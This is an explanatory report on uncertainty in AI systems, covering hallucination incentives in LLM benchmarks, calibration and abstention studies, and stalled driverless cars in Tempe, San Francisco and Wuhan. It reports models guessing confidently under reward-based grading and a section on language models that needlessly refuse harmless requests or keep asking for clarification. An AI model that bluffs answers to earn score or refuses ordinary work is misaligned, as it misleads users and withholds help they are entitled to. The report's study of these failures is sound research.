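Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and should teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading works against this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for an abstention and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use these scores to choose their data, methods and models,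 so they tend to end up with models that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

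### Penalising wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The examiner picks a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

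p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the model's instructions should include the penalty, and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt it, because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

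The mathematics shows that guessing maximises the score under the usual grading, but not how much of a particular model's guessing comes from that grading. It also doesn't establish whether a model will take the penalty for wrong answers into account when told what it is. Several experiments have tested this, with mostly discouraging results.

Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

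In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points on three sets of questions. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question. The models also stated their confidence in each answer, and Wang and colleagues calculated how they would have scored if a program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On the hardest set, with penalties of 10 points or more, this would have raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The model's stated confidence was therefore a better guide to when to answer than its own decisions. But the remaining loss shows that its stated confidence was also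 too high, because a program that acts on calibrated confidence should not lose points on average.

Moon's results suggest that a rise in abstention can be misleading. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with the threshold stated in each question. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the offer to abstain and ignoring the threshold. Moon even supplied the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that the models only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

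Wording affects larger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt, written for GPT-4o, that told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. Under this prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. When the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%.

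These experiments are consistent with the incentive argument. If developers have selected models under grading that rewards guesses, it is unsurprising that the models keep guessing when one sentence in a prompt announces a new rule. The results do suggest that announcing the rule is not enough. It is less clear whether training models to follow the rule would work. Moon trained one seven-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, but it did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training.

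### Rewarding preferred answers and correct answers

Post-training can also distort a model's probabilities directly. OpenAI's diagrams for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward.

In one common form of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then rewards the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns the same bias. The language model therefore earns more reward for a confident answer than for a hedged one, even when both are equally likely to be wrong.

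Moon measured the effect of preference training in the four small open models, whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The gap between confidence and accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points larger after this training than before it. The four training recipes are similar, so this is weaker evidence than four unrelated models would provide.

Preference training does not seem to destroy a model's information about how likely its answers are to be correct. Moon cites earlier work in which the probabilities of models trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until researchers corrected them with a single temperature. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the confidence such models expressed in words was often better calibrated than their raw probabilities.

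Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a computer program. The model typically receives a reward of one for a correct result and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". An exam with no penalty for wrong answers is scored the same way, but here the scores directly shape the model's weights.

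### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI systems respond when no definite answer is possible. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack essential details. For three sets of mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues created unanswerable versions by deleting everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable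 questions on which a model abstained.

Results for 20 models ranged from nearly perfect recall on a set of well-known unknowns to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A definite answer to an unanswerable medical question is particularly dangerous because it gives the clinician or patient no reason to look for the missing information. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. The average recall of Meta's Llama 3.1 barely changed between the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions.

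Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on the mathematics and science questions they had extra training for. When a question lacked information, they often invented it and calculated an answer from it. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

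The open model Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning because its developers released a version after each training stage. Abstention mostly improved during the supervised and preference stages, although it got worse on questions with missing details. It then declined after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The improvement during preference training is compatible with Moon's finding that such training made models more overconfident, because Moon measured probabilities on answerable questions.

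The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but gave a definite answer anyway. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but use it poorly. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain did raise recall without causing many needless abstentions.

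All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 24% drop comes from only two pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on only one commercial reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, and the results were mixed.

### Errors that every sample repeats

A popular way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This works well for facts the model never learned, because its guesses differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for arbitrary answers that vary from one attempt to the next.

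The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered only "2" or "3", so at least five attempts agreed on a wrong number. This is probably because the model receives the word in fragments, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. Asking again doesn't change the fragments. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word first, counts correctly.

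A hypothetical set of 1,000 questions shows how much an agreement check can help. For 800 questions, the model gives the right answer 95% of the time and varying wrong answers the rest of the time. For 150, it picks a date at random. For the remaining 50, it has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. The table shows the results if the system answers only when all its attempts at a question agree.

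| Attempts that must agree | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 760 | 240 |
| 2 | 722 | about 45 |
| 10 | 479 | about 30 |

With two attempts, the random dates almost disappear, and nearly all of the 45 remaining errors come from the 50 questions on which the model has learned something false. Going from two attempts to ten removes a third of these errors, but also a third of the right answers. The ratio stays at 16 right answers for every wrong one because a false belief that the model repeats 95% of the time produces the same pattern of agreement as a true one. Telling false beliefs from true ones requires outside information, such as a reference database, a measurement or a model with different weaknesses.

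Kalai and colleagues tried a two-attempt check on the four commercial models above. It led to fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA but also fewer right ones (see table). Ensembles of image classifiers have the same limit, since their networks can make the same error.

### How often current models are confidently wrong

Wang and colleagues report models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The table shows averages for penalties of 10 points or more, though stated confidence barely changed with the penalty.

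| Model | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 |

A calibration error of 0.50 means that, if Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident at every level of confidence, it was right about 39% of the time when its stated confidence was 89%. The questions are extremely hard, so the gap would probably be smaller on routine ones. Reasoning reduced DeepSeek's calibration error by more than a third, although reasoning models did worse on AbstentionBench. Both results are possible because a model can state its confidence more accurately and still answer when it should abstain.

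These models date from 2025. For newer ones, the best evidence is a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, which counts wrong answers instead of asking models for probabilities. Its factual questions cover subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

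In results from early 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, which means it answered 40% of all questions wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but a net score of 33, so it answered only 22% wrongly. Nearly all the improvement came from withholding answers that would have been wrong. By September 2026, the highest net score Artificial Analysis had recorded was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

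Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. The table compares two leading models on the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures for wrong and withheld answers, and the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon, are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
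| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, so it would rank first under the usual grading. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the strictest version of the rule that Kalai and colleagues tested, which deducts nine points for each wrong answer, the same answers would give Claude Fable 5.1 a heavily negative total and Gemini 4 Carbon a total slightly above zero.

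Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new set, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined to answer or only partly answered most of the rest. On the older set in September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

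## Why do systems stay uncertain again and again when a decision is needed?

A second look at an object reduces uncertainty only if it provides new information. The car's detector processes ten images a second, so it gets about thirty images of a pedestrian in the three seconds before the car arrives. If fog turns her into a grey smudge in one image, the next image, taken a tenth of a second later, will show almost the same smudge, so the detector has fewer than thirty independent chances to recognise her.

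### When another image helps

Suppose a shape ahead is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a post, and each new image favours "pedestrian" by two to one. If the images provide independent evidence, each one doubles the odds, so after five images the odds are 32 to 1, or 97%. If the five images are practically copies of each other, the last four add nothing and the odds remain 2 to 1, or 67%. A program that doubles the odds anyway will combine five uncertain readings into a probability of 97% on one image's worth of evidence, which is a confident error if the shape is a post.

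Most real images fall between these extremes. Suppose the detector averages n distance measurements, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 metres. The typical error of the average, in metres, is

2 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two measurements. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten images reduce the typical error to 0.63 metres. If ρ is 0.9, the typical error is still 1.91 metres after ten images, and more images cannot bring it below 1.90 metres.

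### How often long runs occur

The same dependence between images determines how often a detector stays uncertain for too long. Suppose the detector processes 36,000 images an hour and is uncertain in 10% of them, or 3,600, and the planner can handle four uncertain images in a row but not five.

A run of at least five uncertain images starts whenever five uncertain images follow a usable one. If the images are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.000009 per image. At 36,000 images an hour, that gives 0.324 runs an hour, or about one every three hours.

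Now suppose that an uncertain image is followed by another with probability 0.9, so one uncertain image in ten ends a run. Since 10% of images are uncertain, 1% of all images end a run, which makes 360 runs an hour. A run reaches five images if four more uncertain images follow the first, which has probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 0.656. About 236 runs an hour therefore last at least five images, although the average rate of uncertainty is the same.

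| Length of run | Independent images | Uncertain image followed by another with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 image | 3,240 an hour | 360 an hour |
| At least 2 | 324 an hour | 324 an hour |
| At least 5 | 1 in about 3 hours | 236 an hour |
| At least 10 | 1 in about 35 years | 139 an hour |
| At least 30 | practically never | 17 an hour |

Both detectors have an availability of 90%, so a developer can't tell from that figure alone which one is in the car. The second detector has fewer runs of uncertainty in total, but 17 times an hour it stays uncertain for at least three seconds, which is as long as the pedestrian is in view.

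To estimate the right-hand column for a real system, engineers have to keep test images in their original order and count how often one uncertain image follows another. The estimate may still be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a run of uncertain images is equally likely to end at every image, whereas a fog bank or a dirty lens can last for minutes.

A car's own movement is one source of new information. When the car halves its distance to a pedestrian, she appears twice as tall in the camera image. A car that stops because its software is uncertain loses this source and must rely on other changes in the scene or on information from outside.

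### Demanding more certainty than the input allows

A confidence threshold can be so high that a system will never reach it, however long it waits. Suppose that in fog even the best possible classifier would be right about grey smudges only 85% of the time, and nothing in the images separates the easy smudges from the hard ones. A well-calibrated classifier then gives each smudge a confidence of 0.85, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects all of them for as long as the fog lasts.

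The threshold may also apply to the wrong question. In the example at the start of this report, the detector gave "pedestrian" a score of 0.50 and "road sign" 0.45. Those scores are too close to identify the object reliably, but they are enough to justify braking. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, and p is the probability of a pedestrian, braking is the better choice whenever 99p > 1 − p, which is true for any p above 1%. The planner also doesn't need to wait for the detector to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, since it has to brake for both.

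But a planner can't apply the 1% rule to everything it detects. Many shadows and parked cars have at least a 1% chance of hiding or becoming an obstacle, so the car would hardly move.

In 2010, Trautman and Krause described how uncertainty about where people will walk can stop a robot in a crowd, which they called the freezing robot problem. The robot's planner predicts each person's movement and looks for a path that avoids everyone. The further ahead it predicts, the more places each person might be. In a dense crowd, these places cover all the available space, so the planner finds no path it can classify as safe, and the robot stops.

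Suppose three people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each is 0.6 metres wide, and the planner adds a margin of 0.3 metres on each side for every second it looks ahead. One second ahead, the people and their margins block 3.6 metres, leaving a gap of 0.4 metres at most. Two seconds ahead, they block 5.4 metres, more than the width of the corridor. If the robot waits a second and plans again, the forecast looks much the same.

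Better predictions of each person would shrink the margins, but Trautman and Krause argued that this is not enough. In a tight crowd there may be no gap even if the planner knows everyone's path exactly. People get through because others make room for them, and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves this out. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly. The robot can then head for a gap that it expects people to open as it approaches. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on people to make room, and a person who hasn't noticed the robot won't do so.

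### Changing labels in Tempe

A system can also fail to reach a decision because its outputs keep changing. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed and found that the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 metres a second).

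| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
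| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions (its tracking history) and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the object's class changed, the software stopped using the earlier history. It then could not detect that the object was moving sideways, and in most cases it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

The lost history was probably not the only problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history again, but the software still predicted that she would move along the next lane, because that is the usual goal of a vehicle or a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label would not have guaranteed a correct prediction, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it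 kept detecting them as pedestrians and measured their speed.

The car had time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres (243 feet) away. By a rough calculation, braking from that speed within the software's own deceleration limits would have taken about 42 metres. The car was still about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds, when the label changed to "bicycle". By 1.5 seconds, when the software first predicted that the object was partly in the way, the car no longer had enough room to stop.

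The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator in the driving seat was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. After the delay, a collision was unavoidable, and the software was not designed to brake hard to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

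The NTSB's table lists labels and paths but no confidence values, so it doesn't show whether the software was unsure of each label or confidently wrong several times in a row. Either way, more than four seconds of detections did not give the planner a usable prediction. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when a label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its ineffective oversight of operators.

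### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the taxis sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion.

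In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars wait until a worker answers, which usually happens promptly. Signals began to fail at about noon, but the number of requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 pm. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself.

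Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary traffic. The 829 cars stopped about twice each on average, so the figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" in a summary of a public hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, seems to count stops rather than cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency also says that its records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard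 to separate from that of the power cut. Neither the agency's filing nor the hearing summary contains an independent technical finding about why particular cars stopped.

A simple model shows how a few extra requests per car can stop most of a fleet. Suppose a company has 800 cars, each car requests help once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Ten workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so they are busy about two-thirds of the time and rarely keep a car waiting. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 4,800 requests an hour. The workers can still answer only 1,200, so cars queue until just 200 are moving and 600 are waiting, for an average of 30 minutes per request.

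The company in this example staffed for average demand, which works only if cars need help at different times. A power cut affects all the cars at once, much as fog affects one image after another. It is unclear how closely the example matches Waymo's situation, because Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the disruption an "operational management failure" in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage* and said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows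 a need to regulate remote assistance.

The cars' caution also contributed to the problem. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. If the threshold for sending a request stays the same as a fleet grows, the requests can overwhelm a support team that could handle them when the fleet was small. Needless requests can also tire the people who answer them.

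Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as having a blackout. This gives the cars new information about why the signals are dark, which a stationary camera can't provide. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals.

### Later stoppages

In another mass stoppage, on 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was injured, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, so about a tenth of it may have stopped.

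The most detailed explanation comes from the Chinese press and is not an official finding. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them in traffic. Several vehicles behind them then hit stopped cars. If this account is right, the cars stopped because they lost the connection, not because they were uncertain about the road. Passengers waited up to two hours because the emergency button and in-car telephone brought no effective help. The same article describes a draft national standard that would require a car's own software to cope when communication or remote assistance fails.

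Other stoppages had different causes. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco, some for so long that their batteries ran flat. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes the delays to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which would have held up human drivers too.

In November 2026, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended its service during heavy rain after several cars blocked flooded intersections. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another drove into a flooded road in Atlanta after a software update. The same fleet has therefore both entered floodwater and stopped in front of it, although Engadget gives no evidence that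 the update caused the November stoppages.

Individual stalls are more common than these events. Cummings says they take an average of about 20 minutes to clear, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, which summarises a *Fast Company* investigation of city records.

### Language models that decline or ask too often

Language models can abstain needlessly too. A model may refuse a harmless request because it contains alarming words, surround a correct answer with so many warnings that the reader can't use it, or request details that would not change its answer.

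Needless abstention is harder to measure than wrong answers because a withheld answer can't be graded. Testers can make the model answer anyway and count how often it is right, or give it requests known to be harmless and count the refusals. Many benchmark scores include neither check. The Artificial Analysis benchmark, for example, gives an abstention zero points whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

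The small open models Moon tested abstained on most questions when given the option, and about as often at a stated threshold of 0.5 as at 0.9. Some of the abstentions at 0.5 must have been unnecessary, unless almost none of the answers had a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 of being right. Because the models were small and the questions short, these results are weak evidence of how often a large commercial model declines ordinary requests.

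Even a low rate of questions adds up for an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of stopping to ask for clarification at each step, it will complete a 40-step task without stopping only 13% of the time (0.95<sup>40</sup>). If it works while its user is asleep, it will probably spend part of the night waiting for an answer.

Asking for clarification helps when the reply supplies missing information, such as the dog's weight in the AbstentionBench example. If the user has already replied "use your judgement", asking again will probably add nothing new. An agent can also repeat a question because the first reply is no longer in the text it can process, much as the software in Tempe lost an object's earlier positions. Developers can prevent this by storing the user's replies separately. They can also have the agent ask its questions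 together at the start, then state an assumption and continue wherever a mistake would be easy to correct later.

### Combining evidence over time

The obvious remedy in a car is to judge an object from a series of images instead of each image alone. A tracker can add up the evidence for each class while it follows the object's position. As the post example showed, the tracker has to give less weight to images that resemble each other, or it will become overconfident.

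A tracker can also keep an object's position and speed regardless of its label. In Tempe, the sensors kept detecting something crossing the road, and its sideways movement was relevant whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. A prediction based on movement alone might have been crude, but it would not have restarted with every new label.

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) reviews several monitors that check perception over a series of images. One follows objects through a video and treats a missing object as a possible detection failure. Another estimates how well a detector is performing over a sliding window of recent images, without access to the correct answers. A third, which detected failures in a driving simulator, compares perception outputs over time. Such a monitor can trigger a handover to a person or to a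 simpler, safer system, but it doesn't supply the information the perception system lacks.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Confidence that hovers around a threshold can make a system switch back and forth. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and five consecutive images have confidences of 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.73. The system's status changes with every image, although the evidence hardly changes.

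Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. The system might enter the uncertain state only when confidence falls below 0.60 and leave it only when confidence rises above 0.80. In the example, the system would stay in its current state throughout.

However, hysteresis can prolong uncertainty. If confidence drops to 0.55 and then recovers to 0.75, a single threshold of 0.70 would make the output usable again, but the system with two thresholds still withholds it because its upper threshold is higher than 0.75. Two thresholds therefore reduce how often the system switches, but do not limit how long it stays uncertain.

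### A deadline for the fallback

To limit how long uncertainty can delay a decision, engineers have to set a deadline at which the fallback starts even if the system is still uncertain. The deadline depends on how quickly the fallback works. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, its brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, and it then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 18 metres to stop. If the detector first reports an uncertain object 40 metres ahead, the car can travel another 22 metres before the fallback must start, which gives the detector about 1.6 seconds, or 15 images.

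The timer has to start when the system first detects an object, and it must not restart when the object's label changes. In the Tempe crash, the software started its timer only once a collision was imminent, and the timer delayed braking instead of triggering it.

A deadline doesn't make the detector more certain. With the persistent runs in the table above, the detector would stay uncertain for 15 or more images in a row about 82 times an hour. Braking hard each time would be dangerous, and anyone who could make the detector uncertain on purpose could stop the car. Engineers can make the first response milder by having the car slow to 30 km/h early in a run. This reduces its stopping distance to between 7 and 8 metres and gives the detector more time to collect images from closer up. The car then needs to brake fully only if the object is still in the way and unidentified at the last point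 where the car can stop in time.

Requests for human help need a deadline too. If each of the 800 cars in the model waited at most two minutes and then treated the dark signal as a four-way stop, with ten minutes of driving between requests, at most a sixth of them, or about 133, would be waiting at any time, instead of 600. Such a deadline is acceptable only if the cars can cross safely without confirmation. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are encouraging but don't prove that they can, because remote workers had confirmed some of them.

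## When is an uncertainty interval too wide to use, and what makes it so wide?

An uncertainty interval is too wide to use when its two ends call for different actions, so the acceptable width depends on the decision. A system that reports such an interval can meet every deadline and still leave the planner unable to decide.

Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h, with the same brakes as in the earlier example, needs about 35 metres to stop. If the detector places an obstacle 38 to 42 metres ahead, the planner should brake now, because the car will then stop in time anywhere in that range. If the range is 10 to 70 metres, the right action depends on where in the range the obstacle is. At 10 metres the car can't stop in time and may have to swerve, while at 70 metres it has room to slow down gently.

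An interval's width alone does not determine whether it passes this test. A range of 34 to 36 metres fails if the car can stop in time at 36 metres but not at 34. A range of 80 to 160 metres is forty times as wide, but it passes if the car can drive on for now at either distance. The same applies to sets of labels: "pedestrian or cyclist" is a usable answer, but "pedestrian or plastic bag" is not. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue more generally that a measure of uncertainty gets its meaning from how the rest of the system uses it.

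A planner can always act on the more dangerous end of the range, but a wide range then causes needless braking. The car has to start braking at an estimated distance of 37 metres if every range extends 2 metres either side of the estimate, and at 65 metres if every range extends 30 metres either side.

Often only one end of an uncertainty interval is dangerous. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) examines a vehicle that follows another at a safe distance. That distance depends partly on how hard the leader can brake, and so on the friction between its tyres and the road. High friction is the worst case for the follower, because the leader can then stop in a shorter distance. By the paper's formula, a leader at 72 km/h stops in about 41 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.5 and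 in about 25 metres if it is 0.8, provided its brakes can use all the grip. If the coefficient is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, the follower has to assume 0.8 and stay about 15 metres further back than if the coefficient were known to be 0.5.

### How split conformal prediction builds an interval

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any model into intervals or sets with a chosen coverage. Its most practical version is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe for a model that predicts a number:

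1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts. Train the model on one part and set the other aside as the calibration set.
2. Run the trained model on the n calibration examples and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new input, subtract this error from the prediction to get the lower end of the interval, and add it to get the upper end.

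Suppose an engineer holds out 19 obstacles whose true distances are known, and the detector's errors on them, in metres, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 6.5. For 90% coverage the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 2.0 metres. If the detector estimates that a new obstacle is 40 metres away, the interval is 38 to 42 metres.

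This works because the unknown error on the new obstacle is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when it is ranked with the other 19 errors, provided the new obstacle comes from the same source as the other 19. So the chance that its error is among the smallest 18 is 18 / 20, or 90%. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so the guarantee holds for a bad model too, but a bad model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

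For a classifier, the engineer can define the error as one minus the probability the model gave to the true class. The set for a new image then contains every class whose error would be no larger than the chosen error if that class were the true one.

The argument works only if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. If the engineer collected the 19 obstacles in sunshine and the new one is in fog, the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

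The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With only 19 cases, about one set in twelve would give a true coverage below 80%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* shows how to choose a calibration set large enough to make such low coverage rare.

With 999 cases, the coverage almost always stays between 87% and 93%.

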